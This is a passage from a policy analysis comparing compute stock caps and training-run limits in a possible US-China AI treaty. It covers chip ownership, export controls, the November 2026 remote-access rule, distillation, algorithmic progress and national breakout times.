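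The case for Chinese growth is stronger for the years around 2030. China's memory makers are expanding quickly, and Epoch AI calculates that, under optimistic assumptions, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. Nvidia would still make about seven times as much if its output stayed at the level expected for 2028. Huawei also plans to stack layers of processing circuits, a technique it calls LogicFolding, to compensate for lacking the most advanced manufacturing tools. Its first AI chip to use the technique is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia expects to ship a chip with a similar design.

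China's interest in a freeze may depend on how long it lasts. A freeze until 2030 would protect China while its chip industry is weakest, but a permanent one would hold China to the same ratio even if it later solved its manufacturing problems. Chinese negotiators would therefore have good reason to ask for an expiry date, and American negotiators would have good reason to resist one.

The United States and China would also disagree about the starting date. If the freeze applied to whatever each country held on a future date, both would buy as many chips as possible beforehand, and the United States could add far more. In the example, moving the date from the beginning to the end of 2026 raises the permanent ratio of American to Chinese holdings from 7:1 to 11:1 if China imports nothing. A date in the past would prevent this rush, but the United States would have to give up the chips it had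 added since then.

### Which chips belong to which country

Counting chips by owner gives the United States a much larger lead than counting them by location. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, while five American companies owned over 70%. That is a ratio of about 14 to 1, twice the ratio in the example.

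Part of the difference comes from smuggled chips, which Epoch AI leaves out of the ownership figures. If smuggled chips make up a third of China's total, including them would reduce the ratio to between nine and ten to one. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* also puts the American advantage at roughly 10 to 1, after weighting each country's processors by their effectiveness. A freeze would make permanent whichever ratio the negotiators chose, so China would want its smuggled chips counted when its ceiling was set. The United States would have to decide whether to legalize chips that its laws were meant to keep out of China.

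If a treaty counted chips by location, American companies could keep expanding by building data centers in countries without a cap. Counting by owner would prevent this. It would affect China less, since McGuire found no evidence that any Chinese company owned and operated a data center outside China containing a large cluster of AI chips.

Chinese companies rent chips abroad, and neither method would count these toward China's ceiling. If they rent 1.2 million H100-equivalents, as ChinaTalk's model estimates, China can use 3.2 million in the example, and the American stock is only about 4.4 times as large. China could also rent more after a freeze. To prevent this, a treaty could count chips by user, but cloud companies' customers change, so inspectors would need regular access to rental records.

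### Replacing old chips with faster ones

AI chips typically last a few years, so a cap without a right to replace them would gradually shrink both countries' stocks. Both countries could probably maintain their frozen stocks from their own companies' production. If chips last four years, the United States would need to replace 3.5 million H100-equivalents a year, about 15% of Nvidia's 2026 output. China would need to replace 500,000, more than half of Huawei's.

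If the treaty counted chips, replacing old ones with new ones would greatly increase the American lead. Nvidia's average chip in 2026 equals 3.9 H100s, while Huawei's equals about 0.6. If both countries held only H100s, the United States could replace each one with an average new Nvidia chip and raise its total to about 55 million H100-equivalents with the same number of chips. China would gain nothing from replacing its H100s with Huawei's slower chips, so the American lead would rise from 7 to 1 to about 27 to 1.

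A cap on computing speed would avoid this problem, because a country at the cap that installed one chip as fast as four H100s would have to retire four H100s. The MIRI draft defines an H100-equivalent by multiplying a chip's operations per second by the length of the numbers it works on. A chip that performs twice as many operations per second on numbers half as long gets the same score, so a country could not gain room under the cap by choosing a different number format.

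Better chips would still be useful under such a cap. Epoch AI reports Nvidia's claim that its new Rubin design delivers 5.4 times as much computing per megawatt as the previous generation, so the United States could fill part of its cap with chips that need much less electricity for the same computing. Efficient chips are also easier to hide, which is one reason the MIRI draft bans research into better ones. Combined with a freeze, such a ban would preserve the American lead in chip design as well as in numbers, and China would have to abandon LogicFolding before it reached Huawei's AI chips.

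Even computing speed is an imperfect unit, because chips differ in how much of their rated speed they deliver. Huawei's Ascend 910C has about 76% of an H100's rated speed with 16-bit numbers, by the figures in Blablová and Rahman, but researchers at DeepSeek found that it performed only 60% as well. A cap based on ratings would therefore count about a quarter more computing power than these chips provide, so China would have a reasonable claim to a higher ceiling. The shortfall could also shrink as Huawei's software improved, which would give China more useful computing power without exceeding the cap.

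## The case against agreeing to either limit

Many American opponents of a treaty reject both limits because they would rather restrict only China's computing power. Chinese commentators suspect that any limit Washington proposes would have the same purpose.

### Why some Americans would refuse

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that the caps used for missiles don't suit AI. A treaty can cap missiles because inspectors can count them and every missile is a weapon. In their paper, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defense research institute, they describe AI as a general-purpose capability. The same model can draft a legal brief and then a phishing campaign, and an inspector would see no change in what the country owns. Countries compete over chip time, trained models, engineers and electricity,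 and Dodge and Hochberg claim that inspections and ceilings work for none of these. They call treating AI as a countable weapon a "category error". They disclose that Claude, an AI model, largely wrote the part of the paper that makes this argument, and that they edited it.

The legal brief example is a good argument against a treaty on how countries use AI, but it has less force against a run limit or a stock cap, because neither requires inspectors to tell one use from another. The general-purpose argument does count against a stock cap, which would restrict everyone who uses the chips, not just the developers of the largest models.

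Dodge and Hochberg also believe Beijing would sign an agreement and cheat. They argue that American companies would mostly obey a treaty because American law would enforce it, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies didn't have to. They compare this with Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, which the other parties knew about and failed to punish, and with Soviet violations during the Cold War. They add that because China is behind, it gains whenever everyone else slows down.

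The paper's own remedy has a similar weakness. It describes serious failures in American chip controls, citing a fraud case in Singapore and Chinese organizations that sought restricted chips through cloud services, and treats them as evidence that nobody could enforce a treaty. It then recommends stricter controls on the same chips. Both policies depend on knowing where chips go, and a treaty could at least give inspectors access to sites inside China. The better argument for controls is that their failure would hurt the United States less. China could get extra chips by evading either policy, but under a treaty the United States would also have restricted itself.

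This view has had wide support in Washington. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times, before Trump's earlier visit to China in 2026, that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks with China on governing AI. They saw AI as a winner-takes-all race that the United States had to win. The two governments have since agreed to a dialogue, but not to any limit on computing power.

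### Export controls as a one-sided stock cap

American export controls work like a stock cap that applies only to China. China is limited to the chips it can make, the foreign chips Washington allows it to buy, and whatever it can smuggle. The United States faces no limit on its own chips, admits no inspectors, and can tighten or relax the controls without asking Beijing. But the controls can't stop China from making its own chips, and they do nothing about dangerous training runs in the United States.

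Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes the longer lead that supporters hope to gain. Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, estimated in May that American models were at least several months ahead of Chinese ones. It thinks the United States and its allies could "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping chip smuggling, closing Chinese companies' access to foreign data centers, and preventing distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one. A model released in America in 2028 would then have no Chinese equivalent until 2029 or 2030. Anthropic competes with the companies it wants to restrict, so the policy would also help its business.

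Its chief executive has since called for American developers to slow down as well. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that safety work needs time to catch up with what models can do. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 study of American technology controls, explains how the two positions fit together. On this view, the United States can accept a slowdown of its own only if it slows China too, and export controls would do that without China's agreement.

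ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* offers some support for this. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American developers slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to copy. ChinaTalk therefore expects that restricting American developers' computing power would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it, which makes an agreement with China less necessary.

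How well a one-sided cap protects the lead depends heavily on Chinese factories. Rhodium Group modeled two American policies and estimated the ratio of American computing power to that of Chinese companies under each. The last row adds the seven-to-one freeze from the earlier example.

| Policy | Ratio in 2027 | Ratio in 2030 if Chinese chip production stays weak | Ratio in 2030 if it grows strongly |
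|---|---|---|---|
| Looser controls, with China renting from American cloud companies | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict controls on renting, smuggling and sales | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| Freeze at the illustrative ratio | 7 to 1 | 7 to 1 | 7 to 1 |

By 2030, strict controls leave the United States better off than the freeze only if Chinese production stays weak. The comparison is rough because Rhodium Group counts chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, while the seven-to-one ratio excludes them. Still, an American who expects China to solve its manufacturing problems has a reason to prefer a freeze that China would obey.

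### Controlling the total instead of the chip model

Most American controls have set a maximum performance for each chip sold to China. In April 2026, Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Noah Tan of the Carnegie Endowment proposed in AI Frontiers that Washington also manage China's total computing power. They accept that the Trump administration wants to sell chips, and they would allow sales of chips about as good as the best ones China can make in quantity. They would limit the number sold so that the United States kept roughly eight or nine times as much computing power as China. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, wants a stricter rule that would stop sales whenever the ratio fell below ten to one.

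These proposals are close to a stock cap, but China's ceiling would rise as the American stock grew. In the earlier projection without imports, the United States ends 2026 with 32 million H100-equivalents and China with 2.9 million. A ratio of eight to one would put China's ceiling at 4 million, leaving room to sell it 1.1 million, while ten to one would put the ceiling at 3.2 million, leaving room for only 300,000. Rules issued in January would have let China buy up to half as many H200s as American customers did. Phillips-Robins and Tan thought this could mean 2 million chips, which would reduce the ratio in this example to about 6.5 to one.

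The margins are so small that if American analysts underestimated China's stock by just 10%, the real room for sales at a ten-to-one ratio would almost disappear. Phillips-Robins and Tan note that public estimates of Huawei's 2025 production ranged from 200,000 chips to about 800,000. They recommend deciding in advance whether it would be worse to sell China too many chips or to lose sales that would have done no harm. A treaty would face the same problem, although it could require China to declare its holdings.

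### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

Until recently, Chinese companies could legally rent American chips that they were forbidden to buy. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reported in May that Chinese customers held five- to seven-year reservations for much of the computing power from an investment of over $21 billion in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a Commerce Department rule, took effect on 19 November. It requires suppliers to get a license before sending advanced chips to overseas data centers that they know will provide large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. Data centers that already provide such computing power have 90 days to get a license. Officials will decide applications case by case. Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore,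 Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion, also need a license, but American companies that meet reporting requirements are exempt.

National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which, like the MIRI draft's measure, adjusts a chip's speed for the length of the numbers it processes. ChinaTalk calculates that this equals about 760 H100s. At 40% utilization, that many chips would take 38 days to perform 10^24 FLOP, the MIRI draft's limit for a training run, and about a century to perform 10^27. Data centers that share work count together, so a Chinese company can't avoid the rule by dividing one large run among linked sites.

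If the rule worked perfectly, China would lose all 1.2 million H100-equivalents it rents in the example, and the American advantage in usable computing power would rise from 4.4:1 back to 7:1. If it stopped half of the renting, the ratio would be about 5.4:1.

The headline figure in ChinaTalk's analysis is a gain of six months of lead. That is how much later China would reach a given amount of computing power, and its models would probably fall behind in quality by less. In ChinaTalk's model, each additional 10% of rented computing power that the rule stops delays China by slightly more than a month by the end of 2028, so the rule would have to stop somewhat more than half of the renting to delay China by six months.

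Early reports suggest that the rule matters to some developers. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the restrictions could delay Zhipu's next major model, already late, until early 2027 or beyond. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, could go from six months between major releases to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing power. Other companies depend less on foreign data centers, and Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use Chinese chips.

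There are several reasons to doubt that the rule will stop most renting:

- It exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show people on shopping sites and social media. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, is probably the largest customer of the company that runs the two biggest rental sites in Malaysia, according to ChinaTalk. A generous reading of the exemption could leave much of that capacity available.
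- It doesn't cover data centers inside the United States. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* warns that Chinese companies could simply move their renting from Malaysia to Virginia.
- The bureau may lack the legal authority. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau used to advise companies that its regulations didn't cover computing services, and had supported a bill to extend its powers.
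- Chinese companies can rent through intermediaries that conceal who the customer is. ChinaTalk also questions whether the Commerce Department will enforce a rule that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote.

### Why Beijing might refuse

The Chinese objection starts from the same point as the American strategy. In 2024, American officials went to Geneva to discuss the risk of losing control of AI. Four participants told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed this concern as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap".

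Chinese commentators responded in a similar way to Amodei's call for a slowdown. Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), a reprint of a Global Times article, describes American plans to slow AI and plans to race ahead as two ways of containing China. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst, says officials who oppose a pause want to preserve American dominance, while companies that favor one want to keep competitors from catching up. He expects no company to slow down voluntarily: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, calls the safety argument a cover for companies whose huge investments haven't yet given them an overwhelming lead.

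Some evidence supports the article. Amodei's essay combined the proposed slowdown with a request for tighter controls on chip exports to China, and Anthropic had openly aimed for a longer American lead in an earlier paper. The article also cites a Stanford report that put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at only 2.7%. An American proposal to slow down just as China catches up looks suspicious to a reader who believes that figure.

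These comments are limited evidence of what Beijing would accept. Global Times is a state-controlled newspaper, and the people it quotes were discussing a slowdown by companies, not a treaty that would bind both governments. In the same article, the Foreign Ministry responded in more general terms, calling for countries to develop AI openly and together and criticizing fear-mongering and confrontation.

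Dodge and Hochberg, by contrast, claim that Beijing strongly prefers arms control for AI because it would slow the United States. They cite China's 2025 proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization, but they describe it as a proposal for cooperation, shared technology and common rules. That is weak evidence that China wants a limit on computing power, and the Geneva talks suggest that China was more interested in removing the limits it already faced.

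China may also see less need for a limit on itself. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times that American companies are racing to build artificial general intelligence, which could do any intellectual task a person can, while China concentrates on using AI throughout its economy. Beijing could reasonably object to restrictions meant to stop something only Americans are attempting. Daniel Remler, who joined the Geneva talks for the State Department, doubts that China's lag is a choice. Leaders of Chinese laboratories have said publicly that they lack computing power, and some fear they may never catch up.

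### Which limit looks more like a trap

Chinese suspicion is a bigger obstacle to a freeze on chip stocks than to a run limit. A freeze would require China to accept by treaty the chip shortage that export controls created. It would also restrict the chips China needs for the strategy Kennedy describes, which is to use AI across its economy.

A run limit of 10^27 FLOP would answer much of Ma's complaint that Americans want only others to slow down. In the earlier example, American developers would have to stop increasing their largest runs immediately, while Chinese developers could continue for about 17 months. A limit of 10^24 FLOP would be less reassuring, because American companies could keep using large models that China was no longer allowed to match.

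Even the higher limit would leave export controls in place unless the agreement also relaxed them. China would have the right to train a model as large as the best American one, but the United States could still make it harder for China to get the chips to do so. China would probably want to negotiate the limit and the export controls together.

American negotiators have learned to distrust the kind of concession that might reassure China. The Los Angeles Times warns that Beijing could emphasize how far it lags in order to win better terms. It notes that Washington now believes its agreements on China's entry into the World Trade Organization and on cybersecurity put American companies at a disadvantage.

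### Whether a wider gap makes agreement easier

Anthropic argues that the United States has the best chance of working with China on AI safety when the American lead is large, because a country falling further behind has more to gain from any agreement that stops the decline. But if the agreement is a freeze, a wider gap also means China would have to accept a worse ratio.

Rhodium Group's estimates help to show when each effect is stronger. Under strict American controls, China would have one-fifth as much computing power as the United States in 2030 if its production grew strongly, and one-seventeenth if it stayed weak. Let p be the probability Beijing gives to strong growth. Without a treaty, it would expect:

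**China's stock as a share of the American stock = p × 1/5 + (1 − p) × 1/17**

A freeze at seven to one would guarantee China a share of one-seventh. China would do better to refuse only if it thought the chance of strong growth was above about 60%. If Washington waited until 2027 and offered a freeze at twelve to one, China would do better to refuse whenever it put that chance above about 17%. This calculation covers only relative holdings in 2030 and leaves out any fear of AI itself, but it shows why a growing American lead doesn't automatically make China more willing to sign. The United States can use its lead as leverage only by offering China a better ratio than the current one, such as the earlier seven to one.

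The diplomatic record supports neither claim strongly, since pressure on chips has neither ended the talks nor produced an agreement on computing power. Export controls dominated the Geneva talks and helped derail them. Two years later, alarm in Washington and Beijing over Anthropic's Mythos model, which was unusually good at finding ways into computer systems, helped revive discussion of an emergency channel. Xi met Trump in Shenzhen three days after Washington announced the November rule.

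A run limit holds both countries to the same ceiling, so the larger the US lead, the more the United States gives up and the more China gains. The lead that Anthropic wants to use as leverage could therefore make China more willing to accept a run limit and the United States less willing to offer one.

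## What a larger chip stock is worth when every training run is limited

Under a run limit, American developers could use their extra chips to run more experiments, train more models and serve more customers. If that work still produced better AI, a chip stock seven times as large as China's would remain a big advantage. If every chip beyond the limit sat idle, the two countries would end up level. The idea that a run limit would end the American lead assumes that chips matter mainly because they make larger training runs possible.

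### How many runs each stock allows

The number of permitted runs a country can complete in a year is:

**permitted runs per year = chips × share used for training × peak speed × utilization × seconds in a year ÷ run limit**

If each country devoted 10% of its illustrative stock to training, at 40% utilization, the United States would have 1.4 million H100-equivalents for training. In a year, these would perform about 1.8 × 10^28 FLOP, enough for about 18 runs of 10^27 FLOP. China would have 200,000, which would perform about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, enough for 2.5 runs.

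| Run limit (FLOP) | American runs per year | Chinese runs per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 18,000 | 2,500 |
| 10^25 | 1,800 | 250 |
| 10^26 | 180 | 25 |
| 10^27 | 18 | 2.5 |
| 10^28 | 1.8 | 0.25 |

The ratio is seven to one in every row, but it matters much more at the bottom of the table. With a limit of 10^28 FLOP, China would need four years to finish a single run unless it used more of its chips, so its chip stock would hold it back more than the treaty would. With a limit of 10^24, both countries could complete thousands of runs, and either might run out of good ideas before it ran out of chips. A low limit therefore does more than a high one to make the two countries equal.

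### How developers divide their computing power

The 10% share is an assumption, best checked against what AI companies spend. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024 and $1.8 billion on serving users. The final training runs for the models it released cost only about $500 million. These figures come partly from documents that investors saw in September 2024, so they include projections for the end of the year. They also appear to leave out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products.

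Two Chinese developers disclosed similar information when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026) compared the two developers with OpenAI in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*.

| Developer | Period of spending | Research and development computing | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
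| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The shares would probably be higher in FLOP than in dollars, because chips sit idle more during experiments, while developers wait for results or fix failed jobs, than during a carefully planned final run.

Serving users has since taken up a larger share of computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) found that OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between research and serving users in 2025. If final training runs still took a tenth of the research half, they used about 5% of the company's computing power.

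The share for a whole country is lower still, because many chips belong to companies that don't build leading models. Epoch AI's estimates for the five largest American developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 44% of the illustrative American stock. If all five divided their chips as OpenAI seems to, final runs would use about 2.2% of the American stock. The United States could then complete about four runs of 10^27 FLOP a year, and China, using the same share, about one every 22 months. Either government could raise its share if it cared enough about training, so 10% is better read as a commitment a government could make than as current practice.

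According to these figures, developers already use most of their computing power for things other than final training runs, which weakens the claim that a run limit would leave most American chips without a good use.

### What the extra computing buys

Before a final run, developers use their chips to test ideas on smaller models, generate data and train models they never release. A developer with more chips can test more ideas at once, on models closer in size to the final one. According to Epoch AI, a million H100-equivalents could carry out dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's simultaneously.

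OpenAI's recent history suggests how much a company can do without a larger final run. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, the flagship GPT-5 took less computation to train than its predecessor, even as OpenAI's research computing budget rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. But Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger runs once it had learned to scale up post-training. A run limit would have prevented that, and extra experiments would only partly have made up for it.

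More runs also let a developer make several attempts and keep the best. If the quality of the attempts followed a bell curve, the best of 18 would on average be 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of two or three would be 0.6 to 0.8 above it. The advantage shrinks when both countries have many attempts. With a limit of 10^25 FLOP, the best of 1,800 American runs would average 3.4 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 250 Chinese runs 2.8. Developers can also screen methods on small models using little compute, which reduces the value of repeating a full-sized run.

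The United States could also train separate models for programming, biology and military planning, while China might have to choose among them. This advantage is probably smaller than it appears, because a developer can often make a specialized model by training a general one a little further.

The remaining chips could serve users and also improve the answers those users get, because many models do better when they reason for longer, which takes more inference. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the computation needs about 25 times as much inference to match the larger one. The paper's example, a test of difficult science questions, implies about 14 times. On those figures, a country that used seven times as much inference on each task would gain about as much as from a training run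 four or five times larger. However, scores level off after a certain amount of reasoning, and on harder tests the larger model generally gained more from each additional step.

### Where one run ends

All these counts depend on what the treaty treats as a single run. Developers build a model in stages. Pretraining teaches it general patterns from a huge body of data. In reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever worked. A developer may then train it on another model's outputs, and months later on newer data.

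The MIRI draft defines a training run as any computation that optimizes a model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine how it behaves. Scher and colleagues include pretraining, reinforcement learning and even large searches for better training settings, if they change the parameters. But their limits apply to each run, and the definitions have no rule for adding up several runs on the same model. Inspectors could prevent abuse of this gap by refusing permission, but a simpler treaty would lack that safeguard.

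Suppose a treaty limited each training run to 10^27 FLOP, counted every run separately and let developers keep training the same model. An American developer could train a model in run after run until it had used the whole year's supply of compute. The table compares this rule with stricter ones, assuming each country trains a new model on 10% of its chips. The post-training allowance of 10^26 FLOP is illustrative.

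| Counting rule | Most computation in one American model after a year (FLOP) | Most computation in one Chinese model after a year (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Every run counts separately | 1.8 × 10^28 | 2.5 × 10^27 |
| One pretraining run, plus post-training up to 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^27 | 1.1 × 10^27 |
| All training of the model counts together | 10^27 | 10^27 |

If each training run were counted separately, the United States would regain its seven-to-one advantage in the size of the finished model. A run limit meant to make the countries equal therefore needs either a cumulative count, as in Aguirre's proposal, or a tight limit on post-training.

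A cumulative count would be harder on the United States if it included existing models. In the earlier example, the largest American model has already used 10^27 FLOP, so its owner could not train it any further, even to correct a dangerous fault. The largest Chinese model has used 10^26 FLOP, so its owner could add nine times that amount. Under a separate post-training limit, such as MIRI's 10^23 FLOP, each country could still add up to 0.1% of the original computation to its best model, and the American model would stay ahead.

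Distillation, or training on another model's outputs, is the hardest case. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's abilities with only 3% of the computation used to train the original. If a treaty did not count the larger model's training, both countries could use this loophole. American developers could use spare chips to generate training data, which falls outside MIRI's definition of a training run because it changes no parameters. Chinese developers could keep distilling American models. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's report that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude.

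If the treaty counted the larger model's training toward the smaller model's total, a small Chinese model that learned from a 10^27 FLOP American one would already be at the limit. This rule would hurt whichever country relied more on copying, but to enforce it, inspectors would have to work out where the training data came from.

The loophole is also becoming cheaper to use. Ruiloba Portilla found that the cost of reaching a given score on a broad set of tests fell by a median factor of about 73 per year. Leaving out one unusual group of models and weighting the rest by reliability lowers that factor to 27. As inference gets cheaper, companies can generate more data for the same money. Outsiders can't see how much companies already use models to train better ones of the same size.

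### Who gains from better methods

Once training runs stop growing, new models improve mainly through better methods and data. The threefold annual gain behind MIRI's low limit comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They studied more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 90% interval of two to 22 months. They looked only at pretraining.

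Later estimates are higher. Epoch AI's essay gives a best guess of 10× a year, including post-training, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the models that matched an existing level of ability with the least training so far, which is closer to a follower's position. How long a low limit would be useful depends on which estimate is right.

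| Estimate | Annual fall in the computation needed | Time until a 10^24 FLOP run matches today's 10^27 |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | About 3 times | 6.3 years |
| Epoch AI | About 10 times | 3 years |
| MIRI | About 60 times | 1.7 years |

Whether this progress favors the United States depends partly on how much computing power it takes to discover a new method. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* examined 36 methods behind two well-known open models, one American and one Chinese. Researchers with no more than eight H100s could have developed half of them. The experiments behind the transformer, the design that most language models now use, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which a million H100-equivalents could perform in a tenth of a second.

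That evidence favors China, since its stock is more than large enough for this kind of work. But it favors China less than it seems to, because the study counted only published experiments and left out failed ones. The computation used to develop new methods was also growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, developing a typical method would take 10^24 FLOP by 2028. China could still run about 2,500 such projects a year with a tenth of its chips, while the United States could run 18,000.

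The case for an American advantage is that some methods work better in larger models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small transformers and LSTMs, an older design. The transformers were about eight times as efficient as the LSTMs at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. They find that the transformer and a better balance between model size and data account for most of the past gains they could explain, and that both help more as runs grow. They conclude that developers with more computing power have benefited most. But their experiments were tiny, and Epoch AI points out that the paper extrapolates across five orders of magnitude.

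If they are right, a run limit would remove this American advantage. Both countries would train at the same maximum size, so both would get the same benefit from a method that works best in large runs. Progress would probably also slow, because some past improvement came from using a few good methods at ever larger sizes, and the times in the table would then be too short. A very low limit would also change which methods were useful. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that techniques meant for large models made the smaller ones in its experiments worse, while other techniques improved efficiency by up to 3.5 times.

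### How Chinese developers have kept up

Chinese developers have had much less computing power than American ones, so their record offers some evidence of what a larger stock is worth. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Yet according to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of only seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

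Efficiency explains part of this. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* notes that Meta used 30.8 million GPU-hours on H100s for the final run of Llama 3.1 405B. But DeepSeek's most effective techniques work best at large scale, so its efficiency is not evidence that a developer can do without big runs.

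Copying explains another part. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which a leading laboratory makes an advance, and others work out what it did and reproduce it. Chinese laboratories also learn from one another, because most of them publish their models. Luong's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that this openness has helped them stay close to the leaders despite having fewer chips. In July 2026, Moonshot released a model that rivaled the leading American ones on important tests, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Developers can tune a model to score well on tests, so these results probably understate the gap in ordinary use.

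If followers can skip many of the leaders' experiments, they should spend a larger share of their research budgets on final runs than leaders do. MiniMax did, but its share falls to about 12% without its video models, and Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive.

Under a run limit, the United States might keep a lead in methods alone. If that lead stayed at seven months and methods improved threefold a year, it would be worth roughly 3^(7/12), or 1.9, times as much computation in each run. At tenfold a year, it would be worth about 3.8 times as much. Both estimates are high, because part of the present seven-month lead comes from larger runs. Even so, they are well short of the tenfold advantage in run size that the United States would give up. The lead would also last only as long as American developers kept their methods secret.

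The research restrictions in MIRI's draft would remove most of that remaining advantage. A limit on run size alone would not, so an American negotiator who had to accept a run limit would have good reason to resist the research restrictions and the cumulative count. Either way, if the agreement collapsed, the United States could still use its larger stock for a run the agreement had forbidden.

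## How fast each country could break out under each limit

If one country broke an agreement on computing power, the other would need to find out and respond before the forbidden training run was complete. Breakout time is how long a country needs to complete such a run once it decides to break the agreement. It includes mobilization, which means getting the chips, data and staff ready, as well as the run itself:

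**breakout time = mobilization time + forbidden FLOP ÷ (chips diverted × peak speed × utilization)**

A country's breakout reserve is the stock of chips it could use for a forbidden training run. A stock cap may reduce this reserve, but a run limit does not, however low it is set. Because a stock cap alone does not forbid any particular run, the calculations below assume that every agreement bans new runs of 10^27 FLOP and that some also cap chips.

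### Breakout times under five rules

These estimates assume that each country diverts 10% of its illustrative stock, runs the chips at 40% utilization and needs no time to mobilize. The United States would have 1.4 million H100-equivalents, performing 5.6 × 10^20 operations a second, and would finish the training run in about 21 days. China would have 200,000 and would need about 145 days. The table gives the results for other rules.

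| Rule | United States (days) | China (days) | Gap (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run limit alone, or a freeze, today | 21 | 145 | 124 |
| Run limit alone, after both stocks grow 2.5-fold in a year | 8 | 58 | 50 |
| 90% cut for both | 207 | 1,447 | 1,240 |
| Equal cap at 2 million | 145 | 145 | 0 |
| Equal cap at 14 million, once China reaches it | 21 | 21 | 0 |

In the earlier example, the largest American training run had already used 10^27 FLOP. Breakout here means training a new model on that scale, presumably with better methods.

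A run limit and a freeze start with the same breakout times because neither removes any chips. Under a run limit alone, the times fall as each country adds chips, and after a year the United States would need only 8 days. A run limit therefore allows both countries to train the same models, but how fast each could break out still depends on its chip stock. The United States gives up more under the limit, but it could also break out seven times as fast as China.

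A 90% cut gives both countries more warning, but it widens the gap between their breakout times from 124 days to 1,240. The gap matters if a country responds to cheating by starting a forbidden run of its own. If China secretly began a run today, the United States could start up to 124 days later and still finish first. After the cut, the United States could wait more than three years. China could not win such a race under either rule, even if it learned of an American run on the first day.

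An equal cap at 2 million removes this American advantage by slowing the United States to China's speed. An equal cap at 14 million removes it by letting China speed up, and leaves both countries very little warning. When stocks are equal, the country that starts first finishes first, and its lead equals the time the other takes to notice and start.

The ratios in the table are more reliable than the numbers of days. A country that diverted all its chips would finish in a tenth of the time shown. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* calculates that 27 million H100-equivalents could perform about 3 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days. That is roughly three times the compute per chip assumed here. At that rate, the American run would take about a week and the Chinese run about six weeks.

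Very fast runs may be harder than the formula implies. Training consists of many updates, each building on the last, so extra chips eventually stop saving time. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* puts the limit for efficient training at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP in a three-month run with H100-era technology. The eight-day American run would need only about half the computing speed of that three-month run, but it would have much less time for its updates, so eight days may be too optimistic.

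### How long mobilization takes

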